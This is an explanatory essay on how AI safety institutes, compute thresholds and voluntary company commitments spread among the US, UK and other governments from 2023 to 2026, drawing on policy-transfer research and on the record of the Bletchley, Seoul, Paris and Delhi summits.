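# How AI safety policy ideas moved between the US, UK and other governments

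## What moved between governments, and how transfer is studied

On 1 November 2023 the US government announced plans for an AI Safety Institute, and the next day the British government launched a body with the same name. Both institutes were meant to test frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and neither could order a company to change or withdraw a model. Other governments soon followed. On 21 November 2024, officials from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States met in San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to researchers quoted in Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Innovation*, no earlier institution for governing AI had taken such a similar form under different governments.

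The count of ten is generous because Kenya had given no details of an institute, Australia did not announce one until November 2025, and the Commission took part through its AI Office, a regulator that enforces EU law. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, includes only the British, American and Japanese bodies in a "first wave" of closely similar institutes.

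The one-day gap between the two launches is also misleading, because Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, had already promised "the world's first AI Safety Institute" on 26 October (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). The U.S. Department of Commerce announced the American institute a day before the British launch and named the British one as a partner (*At the Direction of President Biden*, 2023). The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* listed a partnership with the Americans as already agreed. Officials in the two capitals had therefore talked before either launch, so the shared name is unlikely to be a coincidence. Either government may have taken the idea from the other, or both may have taken it from someone outside government.

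### The three policies

The same puzzle arises for two other policies that spread in these years, and it helps to have all three in view.

A safety institute is a state body whose technical staff test and study advanced AI, usually without regulatory powers. The British institute grew out of a £100 million taskforce that was set up in spring 2023 to build national AI capability and turned towards safety that summer (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025, *From Turing to Tomorrow*). Much of these institutes' work is pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body examines a model before its release.

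A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and the EU's AI Act set one of 10²⁵. Thresholds appealed to governments because the most capable models needed far more compute than the rest, so the duties would apply to only a handful of companies.

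Voluntary commitments are public promises that companies make to governments, or that governments broker, with no legal penalty for breach. Leading American developers made a first set at the White House in July 2023. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, a larger group, which included the Chinese company Zhipu AI, promised to write frontier safety frameworks, documents that set out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards.

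| Date | Event | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | American AI companies make promises at the White House | Voluntary commitments |
| October 2023 | Biden's executive order requires reports on models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Compute threshold |
| November 2023 | The US and UK announce their institutes | Safety institute |
| February 2024 | Japan opens an institute | Safety institute |
| May 2024 | Developers promise safety frameworks at Seoul | Voluntary commitments |
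| August 2024 | The EU AI Act enters into force, with a line at 10²⁵ FLOP | Compute threshold |
| November 2024 | Ten governments launch the institutes' network | Safety institute |
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes Biden's order | Compute threshold |
| February 2025 | The UK renames its body the AI Security Institute | Safety institute |
| June 2025 | The US renames its body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Safety institute |
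| September 2025 | California requires large developers above 10²⁶ FLOP to publish safety frameworks | Compute threshold; voluntary commitments turned into law |
| January 2026 | South Korea's AI Basic Act takes effect, with duties above a compute line | Compute threshold |
| Autumn 2026 | The US body becomes the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | Safety institute |

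The vocabulary spread with the policies. Ritchie and colleagues write that the phrase "frontier AI regulation" became common in 2023, after a paper by Anderljung and others defined the target of such regulation as models with capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Within months, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft had founded a Frontier Model Forum, and the British government had renamed its group the Frontier AI Taskforce. Anderljung co-wrote both the 2023 paper and the later history by Ritchie and colleagues, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in this field. They knew the events closely, but they are also describing the influence of their own circle.

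### What researchers ask about a borrowed policy

Political scientists have studied how policies move between governments for decades, mostly in areas like pensions, taxes and smoking. The standard definition, from *Learning from abroad* (Dolowitz and Marsh, 2000), describes policy transfer as people in one political setting using knowledge about policies, administrative arrangements, institutions or ideas from another. Policy diffusion is the wider pattern in which a policy spreads across many jurisdictions and each adoption changes the chance of the next. Gilardi (2012), in *Transnational diffusion*, insists on distinguishing diffusion from convergence. Countries can end up with similar policies without having influenced each other, and influence does not always lead to similar policies.

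Dolowitz and Marsh divided the subject into questions about who transfers policies, why, what they take and where they look. *What Have We Learned from Policy Transfer Research* (Benson and Jordan, 2011) reviewed fifteen years of answers. The original list of those involved had elected officials, parties, civil servants, pressure groups, experts and supranational bodies, and later researchers added corporations, think tanks and philanthropic foundations. Some borrow because they are unhappy with a policy at home, unsure what to do or in need of a respectable precedent, while others do so because a stronger state or institution leaves them little choice. They may take a goal, an instrument, a whole institution or just an idea, or they may draw a negative lesson by treating another government's policy as a warning. Governments usually look first to their own past, then to other governments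 and international organisations.

A policy may be hard to transfer because it is too complicated, because it clashes with earlier decisions or the ruling party's ideology, or because the borrowing government lacks the money and staff to run it. A lack of staff is the obvious difficulty for a body that has to test frontier models.

Benson and Jordan also worry that the concept has stretched too far, since almost any use of foreign knowledge could now count as transfer. The complaint is fair, and it makes the degree of transfer more useful to measure than whether it occurred. Dolowitz and Marsh distinguish four degrees. Copying means taking a policy whole. Gilardi retells a case found by the political scientist Jason Sharman, in which Venezuela's legislators copied Mexico's blacklist of tax havens so literally that their law referred to the wishes of the Mexican legislature. Emulation means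 taking the principle and working out the details at home, as when governments adopt the goal of universal health coverage but each build a different scheme. Combination mixes several models. Britain's child support system of the early 1990s, for example, drew on both Wisconsin's and Australia's. Inspiration is the weakest degree, where a foreign event only prompts a government to act. Autocrats who watched a neighbouring regime fall, for instance, have sometimes passed reforms of their own design to avoid the same fate.

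Dolowitz and Marsh identify three ways borrowed policies tend to fail. Transfer is uninformed when the borrower knows too little about the policy. Venezuela's legislators, for example, copied a Mexican list of tax havens that included Venezuela, and so blacklisted their own country. Transfer is incomplete when the borrower leaves out something that made the policy work. Countries that trade heavily with partners where workers have strong rights tend to adopt similar labour laws, for example, but practice improves less than the law does. Transfer is inappropriate when the borrower ignores differences between the two countries. Bolivia adopted Chilean-style private pension accounts in the 1990s, although such accounts depend on payroll contributions and most Bolivians worked outside formal employment.

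### Why one government's choice affects the next

Research on diffusion mostly uses four mechanisms. One is learning, in which officials look at how a policy has turned out elsewhere and revise their expectations. In Gilardi's example, ministers who doubt that a smoking ban would cut smoking can check cigarette sales in countries that already have one. The more consistent the results, the more their opinion should shift.

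Policies can spread through economic competition. A government that cuts its corporate tax rate puts pressure on others that want the same investment. The evidence that this leads to a general race to the bottom, as economists long expected, is weak, partly because domestic politics constrains governments. Competition can also raise standards. When California tightened its limits on car emissions, manufacturers complied to keep the Californian market, and once they had paid for cleaner designs, they had a reason to want the same rules elsewhere.

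Coercion occurs when a powerful state or international body imposes a policy on another government, usually by attaching conditions to something that government wants. The EU's demands on countries applying for membership are the classic case. One study that Gilardi cites attributes about 40 per cent of the variation in regulatory quality among post-communist countries to the prospect of joining. Yet governments that depended on World Bank money still departed from the Bank's advice on pensions. Gilardi would prefer to exclude coercion from the definition of diffusion because it works from the top down rather than between equals, but includes it because so many colleagues do.

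The fourth mechanism is usually called emulation, but Dolowitz and Marsh use that word for a degree of transfer. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, call it imitation, which is clearer. A government imitates when it adopts a policy in order to resemble another government it admires. Shipan and Volden compare this to a child who jumps off a garage roof because an older brother did. Officials who imitate pay attention to who has adopted a policy, rather than to the policy and its consequences, as they would in learning.

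Shipan and Volden also showed that researchers can distinguish the four mechanisms. They took the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000 and asked what made each more likely to restrict smoking. If cities learn, they should be more likely to adopt restrictions as such laws cover more of the state's population. If they compete, adoption should depend on how much business they might lose to nearby towns. If they imitate, they should respond to what the nearest larger city does, and if they are coerced, to state laws that forbid or replace local ones. Shipan and Volden found evidence of all four. The effect of imitation faded sooner than the others, and large cities learned more and imitated less than small ones.

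Their measure of learning was indirect, though. It captured the opportunity to learn, and they had no record of officials studying results. They defend it by arguing that smoking bans turned out well and that cities rarely repealed them. Nobody could have made that argument for safety institutes in early 2024. Japan opened its institute three months after the British launch, when there were hardly any results to study, so the early followers can't have acted on much evidence that institutes worked.

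### Telling borrowing from separate invention

When several governments adopt similar policies, it is hard to tell whether they copied one another. In 1889 the statistician Francis Galton heard a paper that compared marriage customs across many societies. He objected that some of them might have taken their customs from a common source, in which case the paper was counting copies as independent cases. Studies of policy transfer can also make the opposite mistake and treat independent decisions as copies, because governments that face the same pressure at the same time may reach the same answer alone. *Understanding ripple effects* (Bennett, 1997) raised this possibility for ombudsmen, freedom of information laws and data protection laws, each of which might have spread from country to country or might simply be what growing, democratising states end up with. In AI policy, ChatGPT created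 a common pressure. OpenAI released it in November 2022, it had about 100 million monthly users by early 2023, and governments were under pressure to respond.

With enough countries, statistics can help. The usual method adds a term, known as a spatial lag, to an ordinary regression:

policy(i, t) = ρ × Σⱼ w(i, j) × policy(j, t−1) + β × conditions(i, t) + error

Here policy(i, t) is what country i does in year t, and the sum is a weighted average of what other countries did the year before, where the weights reflect how closely each is tied to country i through trade, language, geography or some other link. If ρ is clearly different from zero after the researcher accounts for domestic conditions and shared shocks, the countries are probably influencing each other. Gilardi describes a study by Beth Simmons and Zachary Elkins that applied this approach to financial liberalisation in 182 countries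 and found that governments followed their competitors for capital and countries with the same dominant religion.

Frontier AI policy had only around ten early adopters of safety institutes, compared with 182 cases. Nearly all adopted them within eighteen months, and most had close ties to all the others, so a regression can reveal little. The alternative is process tracing, which means reconstructing each decision from documents, dates and testimony. It relies on five kinds of evidence, which vary considerably in strength.

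Official documents that cite a foreign model are the easiest evidence of transfer to find. A citation proves that the writers knew of the model, and sometimes that they had studied it. It does not prove that the model changed their minds, because politicians also cite foreign examples to defend what they already wanted to do. Gilardi recounts the Dalai Lama's envoy saying that after President Obama postponed a meeting with the Dalai Lama in 2009, some other governments used the delay as an excuse to avoid meeting him. The lack of a citation does not prove that a government came up with an idea independently, because a prime minister who has promised the world's first AI safety institute has little reason to credit anyone else with the idea.

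Recorded contacts, such as meetings, joint tests and signed agreements, also matter because similarity alone is weak evidence of transfer. Das and Guha (2026) make this point in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, which covers the public lists in which governments record their own uses of AI. They argue that to identify how such a policy spread, a researcher needs evidence of a relationship between the adopters: a borrowed template, technical assistance, membership of the same professional network, or an account from the designers. But a meeting shows only that transfer could have happened. Without minutes or drafts, nobody can tell which ideas were passed on, or in which direction.

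People who change jobs provide firmer evidence of transfer. An engineer who joins a government institute from an AI company brings working knowledge that no published document contains, and Ritchie and colleagues report that the British institute made impressive hires from the leading laboratories. But employers often recruit people who already share their plans. The evidence is strongest when a design choice changed after someone arrived, ideally with a colleague's testimony about who argued for the change.

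Dates can rule out some explanations, since a later policy cannot have been the model for an earlier one. They are much weaker as evidence that one policy influenced another, because a shared shock like ChatGPT would also produce a cluster of adoptions, and because governments announce decisions weeks or months after making them. Because of this delay, the order of the two November 2023 announcements is almost no evidence of which officials had the idea first.

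The most persuasive evidence of transfer is a shared detail that has no good reason to be the same. Venezuela's reference to the Mexican constitution is a clear example, because no Venezuelan drafter would have invented it. Shared numbers and phrases can also be evidence, but some are less arbitrary than they look. A government that wants a round number slightly above the largest existing model has only one or two powers of ten to choose from, so two governments could easily pick the same one independently. A shared detail may also come from a common source. The American and British announcements of November 2023 both contain the word "lockstep", but in both it comes from Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, whom the British release quotes. The repetition is good evidence that the two governments coordinated, but it is no evidence that either copied the other's text.

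A shared name is the least reliable sign of transfer. Das and Guha compared 8,368 records from AI registers and similar inventories covering 72 countries. They coded each inventory's format using 23 possible fields and measured the overlap between each pair. Inventories created within two years of each other were no more alike than those created further apart, and they did not cluster clearly by region. Governments had adopted the same general idea but designed their inventories differently. This fits Diane Stone's observation in *Transfer and translation of policy* (2012) that ideas travel quickly and often but only occasionally become institutions.

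Stone (2003) identified another difficulty that applies to frontier AI policy. The more people and organisations take part in a transfer, the harder it is to trace cause from the exporting country to the importing one. In 2023 ministers, company executives and researchers attended the same summits, read the same papers and sometimes hired each other, so several of them can plausibly claim to be the source of the same policy.

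Claims about how these ideas moved between governments amount to four rival explanations. The first is that officials spread them by meeting at summits and in bilateral talks, comparing plans and taking designs home. The second is that AI companies spread them, because they understood the technology best and had written safety frameworks before governments asked for them. The third is that the ideas spread through an epistemic community, meaning a network of experts with shared beliefs about a problem and a recognised claim to policy-relevant knowledge, whose members advised several governments at once. The fourth is that market size and state power decided the outcome, with governments adopting the policies that access to a large market, rivalry with other states or pressure from Washington made worthwhile.

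## The case that officials and summits carried the ideas

Until the autumn of 2023, governments that wanted to know whether a new AI model was dangerous mostly had to rely on what its developer told them. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, complained that only the companies had been testing the safety of new models. In the officials' account, ministers and civil servants noticed this gap, found counterparts abroad with the same problem, and built the summits and agreements through which institutes and company promises then spread. Researchers and companies may have had many of the ideas first, but they could not have brought the American and Chinese governments to the same meeting, set up a public laboratory, or promised one state's test results to another.

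Sunak directly credited politicians, saying the testing plan agreed at the summit was possible because he and Vice President Kamala Harris had decided to establish the two institutes. He was closing his own summit, so his account is weak evidence on this point, and reporting from the day before is more useful. *The UK and US are setting up national AI safety institutes* (2023), published by the news site Sifted, reported an official involved in the talks as saying that the British would try the next day to persuade many other governments to create institutes too. Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, told the same reporters that countries had been working "in silos" and had to stop.

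British officials were plainly trying to export a policy, and other governments were interested but already had plans or preferences of their own. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, said the EU was planning a permanent research structure under its AI Act, and that this structure would have to cooperate with the two institutes to avoid duplicating their work. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French digital minister, found the idea of a network "very useful" and expected to connect it to expertise centres that France and Canada already had. The Dutch minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, preferred a design in which companies would pool their safety research in a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

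### What passed through each summit

Britain had good reason to want to host. As Ritchie and colleagues point out, it lacks America's influence over the AI industry, the EU's power to shape markets and China's economic weight, so convening other governments was one of the few ways it could affect the outcome. The idea also predated Sunak's government. In April 2018 a House of Lords committee suggested that Britain convene international discussions on the ethical use of AI, beginning with a global summit in London by the end of 2019.

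The summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, was about frontier AI. The government had set five objectives, which ministers reported on in UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023): a shared understanding of the risks, a process for further international work, safety measures for individual companies, joint research on matters such as testing, and a display of what AI could do for good. The UK government (2023) announced the Bletchley Declaration on the first day, with the support of 28 countries and the EU. The declaration addressed the first two objectives in general terms.

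A smaller group made the more consequential agreement on the second day. Ten countries and the EU met leading AI companies to discuss testing models before and after release. According to the chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the governments recognised that they had an increasing role in making sure outsiders evaluate frontier models. They planned to invest in their own testing capability, share results where it was safe, and work towards common methods and eventually standards. China had signed the Declaration but was not part of this group.

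At Bletchley, a wide group of governments that included China agreed on a description of the risks, while a narrow group of American allies and partners heard a proposal for what a state should do about them. Of the ten governments that launched the institutes' network a year later, all but Kenya had taken part in the testing session. This overlap suggests that the summit spread the proposal, but doesn't prove it. Britain may have invited the governments most likely to build such bodies anyway, and Germany and Italy attended the same session without joining the network at its launch.

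The summit also launched an international scientific report on AI, which Sunak said was inspired by the IPCC. Governments borrowed the general idea but few of the procedures. The IPCC's member governments approve its summaries line by line, while the countries' representatives on the AI report's panel only advise its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report has lasted better than most summit products. According to Rachovitsa's *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, about 100 experts worked on the 2025 edition, representatives of thirty countries gave advice, and the British technology department provided operational support.

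In November 2023 British ministers were still describing the next summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, as a "mini virtual Summit" that South Korea would co-host within six months. Korea wanted innovation and inclusion on the agenda alongside safety, and the leaders' declaration gave all three equal weight. The eleven participants in the Bletchley testing session also agreed to promote cooperation between their safety institutes, which led to the network. Sixteen companies promised to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models. Seoul is the best example among the four summits of a meeting that carried ideas, since others made commitments there based on ideas Britain had promoted six months earlier.

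France, the host in February 2025, wanted a broader agenda. Before the Bletchley summit ended, the French minister Barrot had told Sifted that work on the gravest risks must not distract governments from privacy, copyright and the benefits of open-source models. The Paris meeting dropped "safety" from its title to become the AI Action Summit, and the United States and Britain refused to sign its statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. Rachovitsa connects the refusal to the renaming of the British and American institutes later that year, and interprets the British decisions as alignment with new American priorities. If that is right, an idea did pass from officials in Washington to officials in London around the time of the summit, but the summit only made it visible.

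India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The hosts wanted to discuss development and poorer countries' access to AI, and dozens of governments, including those of the US and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration on those lines. Across the four summits, the agenda closely followed the host's priorities. This supports the claim that officials mattered, but it also made the summits an unreliable way to spread any particular policy. For example, a British proposal for state testing could dominate a meeting in Buckinghamshire and be a minor item in Paris fifteen months later.

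Some of the ideas moved through older international bodies. Sunak said the testing plan built on the G7's Hiroshima process, a set of principles for advanced AI, and on the Global Partnership on AI, which governments had set up in 2020. Rachovitsa largely credits the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, with turning such principles into practice. Its staff run the reporting scheme for the G7's code of conduct, and many of the companies that made promises in Seoul have submitted reports to the scheme. Because the OECD has a permanent secretariat, it can continue a project after the host of a summit has lost interest.

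### What a deadline does

A summit has a fixed date, and each delegation wants something to announce that day. A visiting minister who arrives with nothing while others announce institutes will look unprepared. Officials with only a few weeks to prepare can't pass a law or complete a research programme, so they look for a proposal that someone has already written, that costs little, that needs no vote in parliament and that the other guests will accept. A new institute without regulatory powers meets these conditions well, and so does a voluntary promise by a company.

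The weeks around Bletchley followed this pattern. President Biden signed his executive order on 30 October, two days before the summit opened, and both institutes followed while it was under way. Before the summit, the British government published an overview of emerging safety practices, and seven companies, including Amazon and OpenAI, published their own safety policies in response. In the statement to Parliament that reported all this, ministers also promised a response to their domestic white paper on AI regulation by the end of the year. No foreign leaders were waiting for that response, and it came late, in February 2024. One late paper is weak evidence, but the deadline theory predicts this contrast.

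A summit deadline favours ideas that are ready, whoever wrote them, but it also favours some kinds of policy over others. This weakens the officials' case, because summits explain the spread of institutes and company promises reasonably well but the spread of compute thresholds poorly. The testing statement contains no threshold and could hardly have contained one, since a threshold is useful only when a legal duty is attached to it. The EU's threshold came out of negotiations over a law that the Commission had first proposed in 2021. Biden may have timed his order to precede Bletchley, but that would explain the order's date and not its threshold.

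### Agreements between pairs of governments

Summits mostly produce written statements, which rarely convey the know-how needed to test a model. Officials built a second channel to share that know-how. In April 2024 the American and British institutes signed an agreement to test advanced models jointly, share research insights and access to models, and transfer expert staff, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*.

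A joint test requires two teams to agree on which questions to put to a model, how to score the answers and which results should cause alarm, so their methods tend to converge even if their countries' laws do not. Shared access was especially valuable to Britain because most of the leading developers are American. But an agreement is only a statement of intent. A convincing case that ideas moved this way would require evidence of which tests or methods changed after the two teams worked together.

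Britain and Canada first announced a similar partnership in May 2024 and renewed it on 13 October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) describes three additions. The two governments will develop interoperable standards, so that each can recognise security practices the other has approved. They will pass sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They will also hold regular exchanges on new capabilities, emerging risks and evaluation methods.

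The first two additions change what governments can do through the channel. A test that reveals how to make a model help with a cyberattack is too dangerous to publish, but one government can warn another about it through an intelligence channel. Mutual recognition of standards would give one country's design choices practical force in the other, which a shared research paper can't do.

The agreement is weaker on staff exchanges. At Bletchley the governments planned to "explore arrangements for skills exchange and secondments", and almost three years later Britain and Canada were "exploring staff exchanges". Officials who had been running a busy exchange programme would probably have mentioned it, though the drafters may have reused a familiar phrase.

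### Burnham and the Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham became British prime minister in July 2026, and nothing suggested that he would revive summit diplomacy on AI. Shortly before he took office, Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that Burnham and his team did not see AI as a priority in itself. Britain was due to hold the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027. When the previous prime minister confirmed the presidency, the UK government's *Growth and opportunity set to be at the heart of UK-hosted G20* described a summit about growth, trade and investment.

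By late September Burnham's position had changed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reports that he told journalists that warnings from people who understood AI had made him think again. He argued that Britain could be an "honest broker" because of its relationships with the US, the EU and China and the expertise of its AI Security Institute. In his first speech to the UN General Assembly, on 22 September, he promised to use the G20 to seek one set of global principles and standards for frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *'Rise to this moment'*, notes that he also announced, without giving details, an AI defence partnership with the United States to protect critical national infrastructure.

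A few hours earlier President Trump had told the same assembly that his country would have nothing to do with a "globalist scheme of control" over AI. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* also reports that Britain had not joined an initiative on global rules led by Norway and Finland and supported by more than twenty countries, including Germany, Canada and Ireland. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet minister, criticised Britain's absence, calling those countries its "natural allies". He thought the government was holding back partly to protect its institute's access to American models. Burnham answered that his G20 plan would bring such initiatives together.

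On 30 November Burnham named the plan the "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out its four guardrails. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and intervene. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be able to trust that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. He promised that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, so a summit date again set the timetable for a technical document.

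As of early December 2026, the Compact consists of a title and four aims. The third repeats, in more general language, what a smaller group of governments discussed at Bletchley. The G20 works by consensus, so American opposition could block the text or strip it of substance. The group also already has a very different compact, on productivity, competitiveness and reindustrialisation, which came out of a meeting in North Carolina on 2 September. The G20 Research Group's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026) reproduces the text. Burnham has until the Manchester summit in November 2027 to bring the two agendas together, but in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, Barker (2026) doubts that this timetable will hold, given Burnham's first four months in office.

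### Did officials supply the content?

Burnham's change of mind is a useful test because the official channels were in place before he had a proposal to make. In July his government inherited the institute and Britain's turn to lead the G20 in 2027, but the published plans for that summit were about growth and trade. The push came from the warnings he mentioned in September and from conversations with the institute and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the days before his November announcement. People with technical knowledge told him what the problem was, and he chose the venue, the deadline and the slogan.

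But one of those sources was inside the state, which supports the case for the officials. The institute wrote to Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). In 2023 Sunak had complained that only companies tested models. Three years later a prime minister could ask his own civil servants, so the channel that officials built had also become a source of ideas.

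The evidence that officials originated the content is weaker for 2023 itself. A parliamentary committee had suggested a summit on ethics, and someone changed the subject to frontier risks in the following five years. The British overview of safety practices described methods that were already emerging, so it seems to have compiled ideas more than it introduced them. It is also unclear who should count as an official. Frontier AI Taskforce staff gave the demonstrations of risk that informed the discussions at Bletchley, and Sifted describes the taskforce as a panel of AI experts under a technology entrepreneur, Ian Hogarth. Although the taskforce worked for the government, its ideas are hard to credit to the civil service.

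Defenders of the officials can reply that this is the wrong test, because a principle such as "governments should be able to test frontier models" is not yet a policy. Someone has to decide which department will do the testing, what legal authority it will have, who will fund it and what right it will have to see a company's model. The governments at Bletchley deliberately left these questions open, agreeing to act according to their circumstances and "in accordance with their locally applicable legal frameworks".

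The governments' approaches differed from the start. Britain set up its institute to test the next generation of models. The US put its institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a standards agency, and also assigned it to write guidance for regulators on matters such as watermarks and discriminatory algorithms. The EU planned its research structure under a binding law. In each case officials decided what the body could do. On this argument, they helped create the policy by adapting a borrowed idea to domestic law.

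The reply is good as far as it goes, but it can credit officials with too much. Every borrowed policy needs some redrafting, so if any change counts as authorship, officials get credit for every policy they borrow and the claim stops being informative. A fairer standard is whether the redrafting changed what the policy does. The EU's version meets this standard because a research structure attached to a regulator has different uses from an institute that depends on companies' goodwill. Merely renaming an institute would not meet it. This standard also shifts credit away from the summits, since adaptation is mostly the work of lawyers, budget officials and legislators at home, many of whom never went to Bletchley or Seoul.

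## The case that AI companies supplied the ideas

Officials can only adapt a design that someone has given them, and in 2023 the people who knew most about frontier models worked for a few AI companies. On 4 May President Biden dropped in on a White House meeting with the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. He hoped they could "educate us as to what you think is most needed to protect society", according to MeriTalk's *White House Convenes Tech CEOs, Scolds on AI Responsibility*. On 16 May OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to a Senate subcommittee, and on 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. By 20 June, more than four months before the Bletchley summit, Altman had spent a month touring world capitals, meeting heads of government and calling for global regulation, according to a Time investigation quoted in Practice Source's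 *Time Magazine Exclusive*.

The case that AI companies supplied the ideas rests partly on their access and their inside knowledge of the models. Most of the ideas that spread were also easy for companies to accept, because neither the institutes nor the voluntary commitments could force them to do anything. Compute thresholds fit this case less well because they do bind companies, but Altman had suggested one himself.

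Companies can influence policy by supplying information, setting the agenda or vetoing what they dislike. A company supplies information when it teaches officials facts or methods and leaves the decision to them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that the dominant firms supplying this expertise have interests of their own. A company sets the agenda when it influences which dangers and remedies officials consider. It exercises a veto when it stops or weakens a measure that officials want, whether by lobbying, threatening to leave the market or withholding the access to models that safety institutes depend on. Supplying information and setting the agenda can spread a policy from one country to another, while vetoes mostly explain which parts were dropped as it spread.

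### What governments heard in 2023

The official accounts of the May meetings are short, and they differ. The White House's *Readout of White House Meeting with CEOs* (2023) lists three topics, which are openness about AI systems, ways to evaluate their safety, and protection against attack. Evaluation later became the main work of the safety institutes. But in this account the officials made the demands. They called the meeting to share their concerns and referred the companies to two documents the administration already had, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the AI Risk Management Framework.

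The British account, UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), is a joint statement by Sunak and the three chief executives. It says they discussed risks including "existential threats", a phrase missing from the American readout. It also mentions "voluntary actions that labs are considering" and international collaboration on safety. The companies put their names to the British text but not the American one, so the more dramatic language may well have come from them. But Sunak's advisers may have wanted it too, and the joint statement doesn't show who proposed what.

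Altman's Senate testimony is much better evidence because the questions and answers are on record. In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Senator John Kennedy tells the witnesses that this is their chance "to tell us how to get this right" and asks for specific rules. Altman proposes an agency to license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities". He also proposes independent audits and tests for dangerous capabilities that a model would have to pass before release, including a test of whether it could copy itself and escape.

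Senator Jon Ossoff then asked what a law should cover. Altman said the easiest way, though perhaps not the best, was to set a compute threshold, which would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred thresholds based on what a model could do, such as help create new biological agents. Biden's executive order included a compute threshold five months later, and companies later built their safety frameworks around capability thresholds. Altman may have been repeating what researchers had told him, but the advice the senator got from a company was close to what governments later did.

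Congress never created the licensing agency, although it was the most forceful of Altman's proposals and several senators liked it. This counts against the simplest version of the case, that governments adopted whatever the companies asked for. The companies also gave senators conflicting advice. Christina Montgomery of IBM said at the same hearing that no new agency was necessary and that the law should regulate uses of AI, with different rules for different risks.

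The Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft announced on 26 July 2023, let the leading developers speak together. It aimed to support safety research, identify good practices and share knowledge with policymakers. Five days earlier, the four companies had promised at the White House to establish or join a forum for shared safety standards, so the body was partly a product of negotiation with officials. It still gave the companies an advantage, because a government that wanted to know what good practice looked like could now consult an organisation founded by the companies it might regulate.

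### How researchers have tried to measure company influence

Most contact between companies and officials is private, so researchers have to ask the people who see it. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, conducted in January and February 2024. Thirteen were with Americans or people working on American policy, from government, universities, research organisations, think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Three were with people at European think tanks and one was with an expert at a British think tank. The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

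Agenda-setting came up as important in 15 of the 17 interviews and direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13. Influence over academic research came up in ten, and the selective release or withholding of information in nine. The status of technology executives and influence through the media each came up in seven. One interviewee said that companies' own safety policies and the White House commitments "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. Another said governments were often very deferential to industry, and that the perception of an industry consensus was "by far the biggest channel of influence".

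Wei and colleagues studied regulatory capture, which they define as a policy outcome that results from industry influence and goes against the public interest. By this definition, a company that persuades a government to adopt a good policy has not captured it. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was already captured. When they worried about the future, they mostly feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hurt competitors, and one of them rejected the idea that rules would add much of a barrier when a training run costs a billion dollars.

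The numbers show how many interviews named a channel, not how much that channel changed policy. The sample was small and not random, and showing people a list of channels probably prompted some answers. The researchers excluded anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models, which kept out company spin but also left out the people who know what the companies were trying to do. Think tanks and advocates compete with companies for officials' attention and may overrate their rivals' influence. The study covers only American policy and leaves out cases where company influence did good. It supports the claim that companies affected what Washington discussed, but it offers little evidence about how an idea got from Washington to London or Seoul.

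Companies look less dominant in formal consultations, which leave better records. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) extracted every source cited in 2,664 comments that organisations and individuals sent to American federal agencies in 40 consultations on AI. For comments of the same length, businesses offered less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the theory that companies capture regulators by controlling information. This result mainly rules out influence through public comments, since a chief executive who can speak to the president has less need to cite evidence in them.

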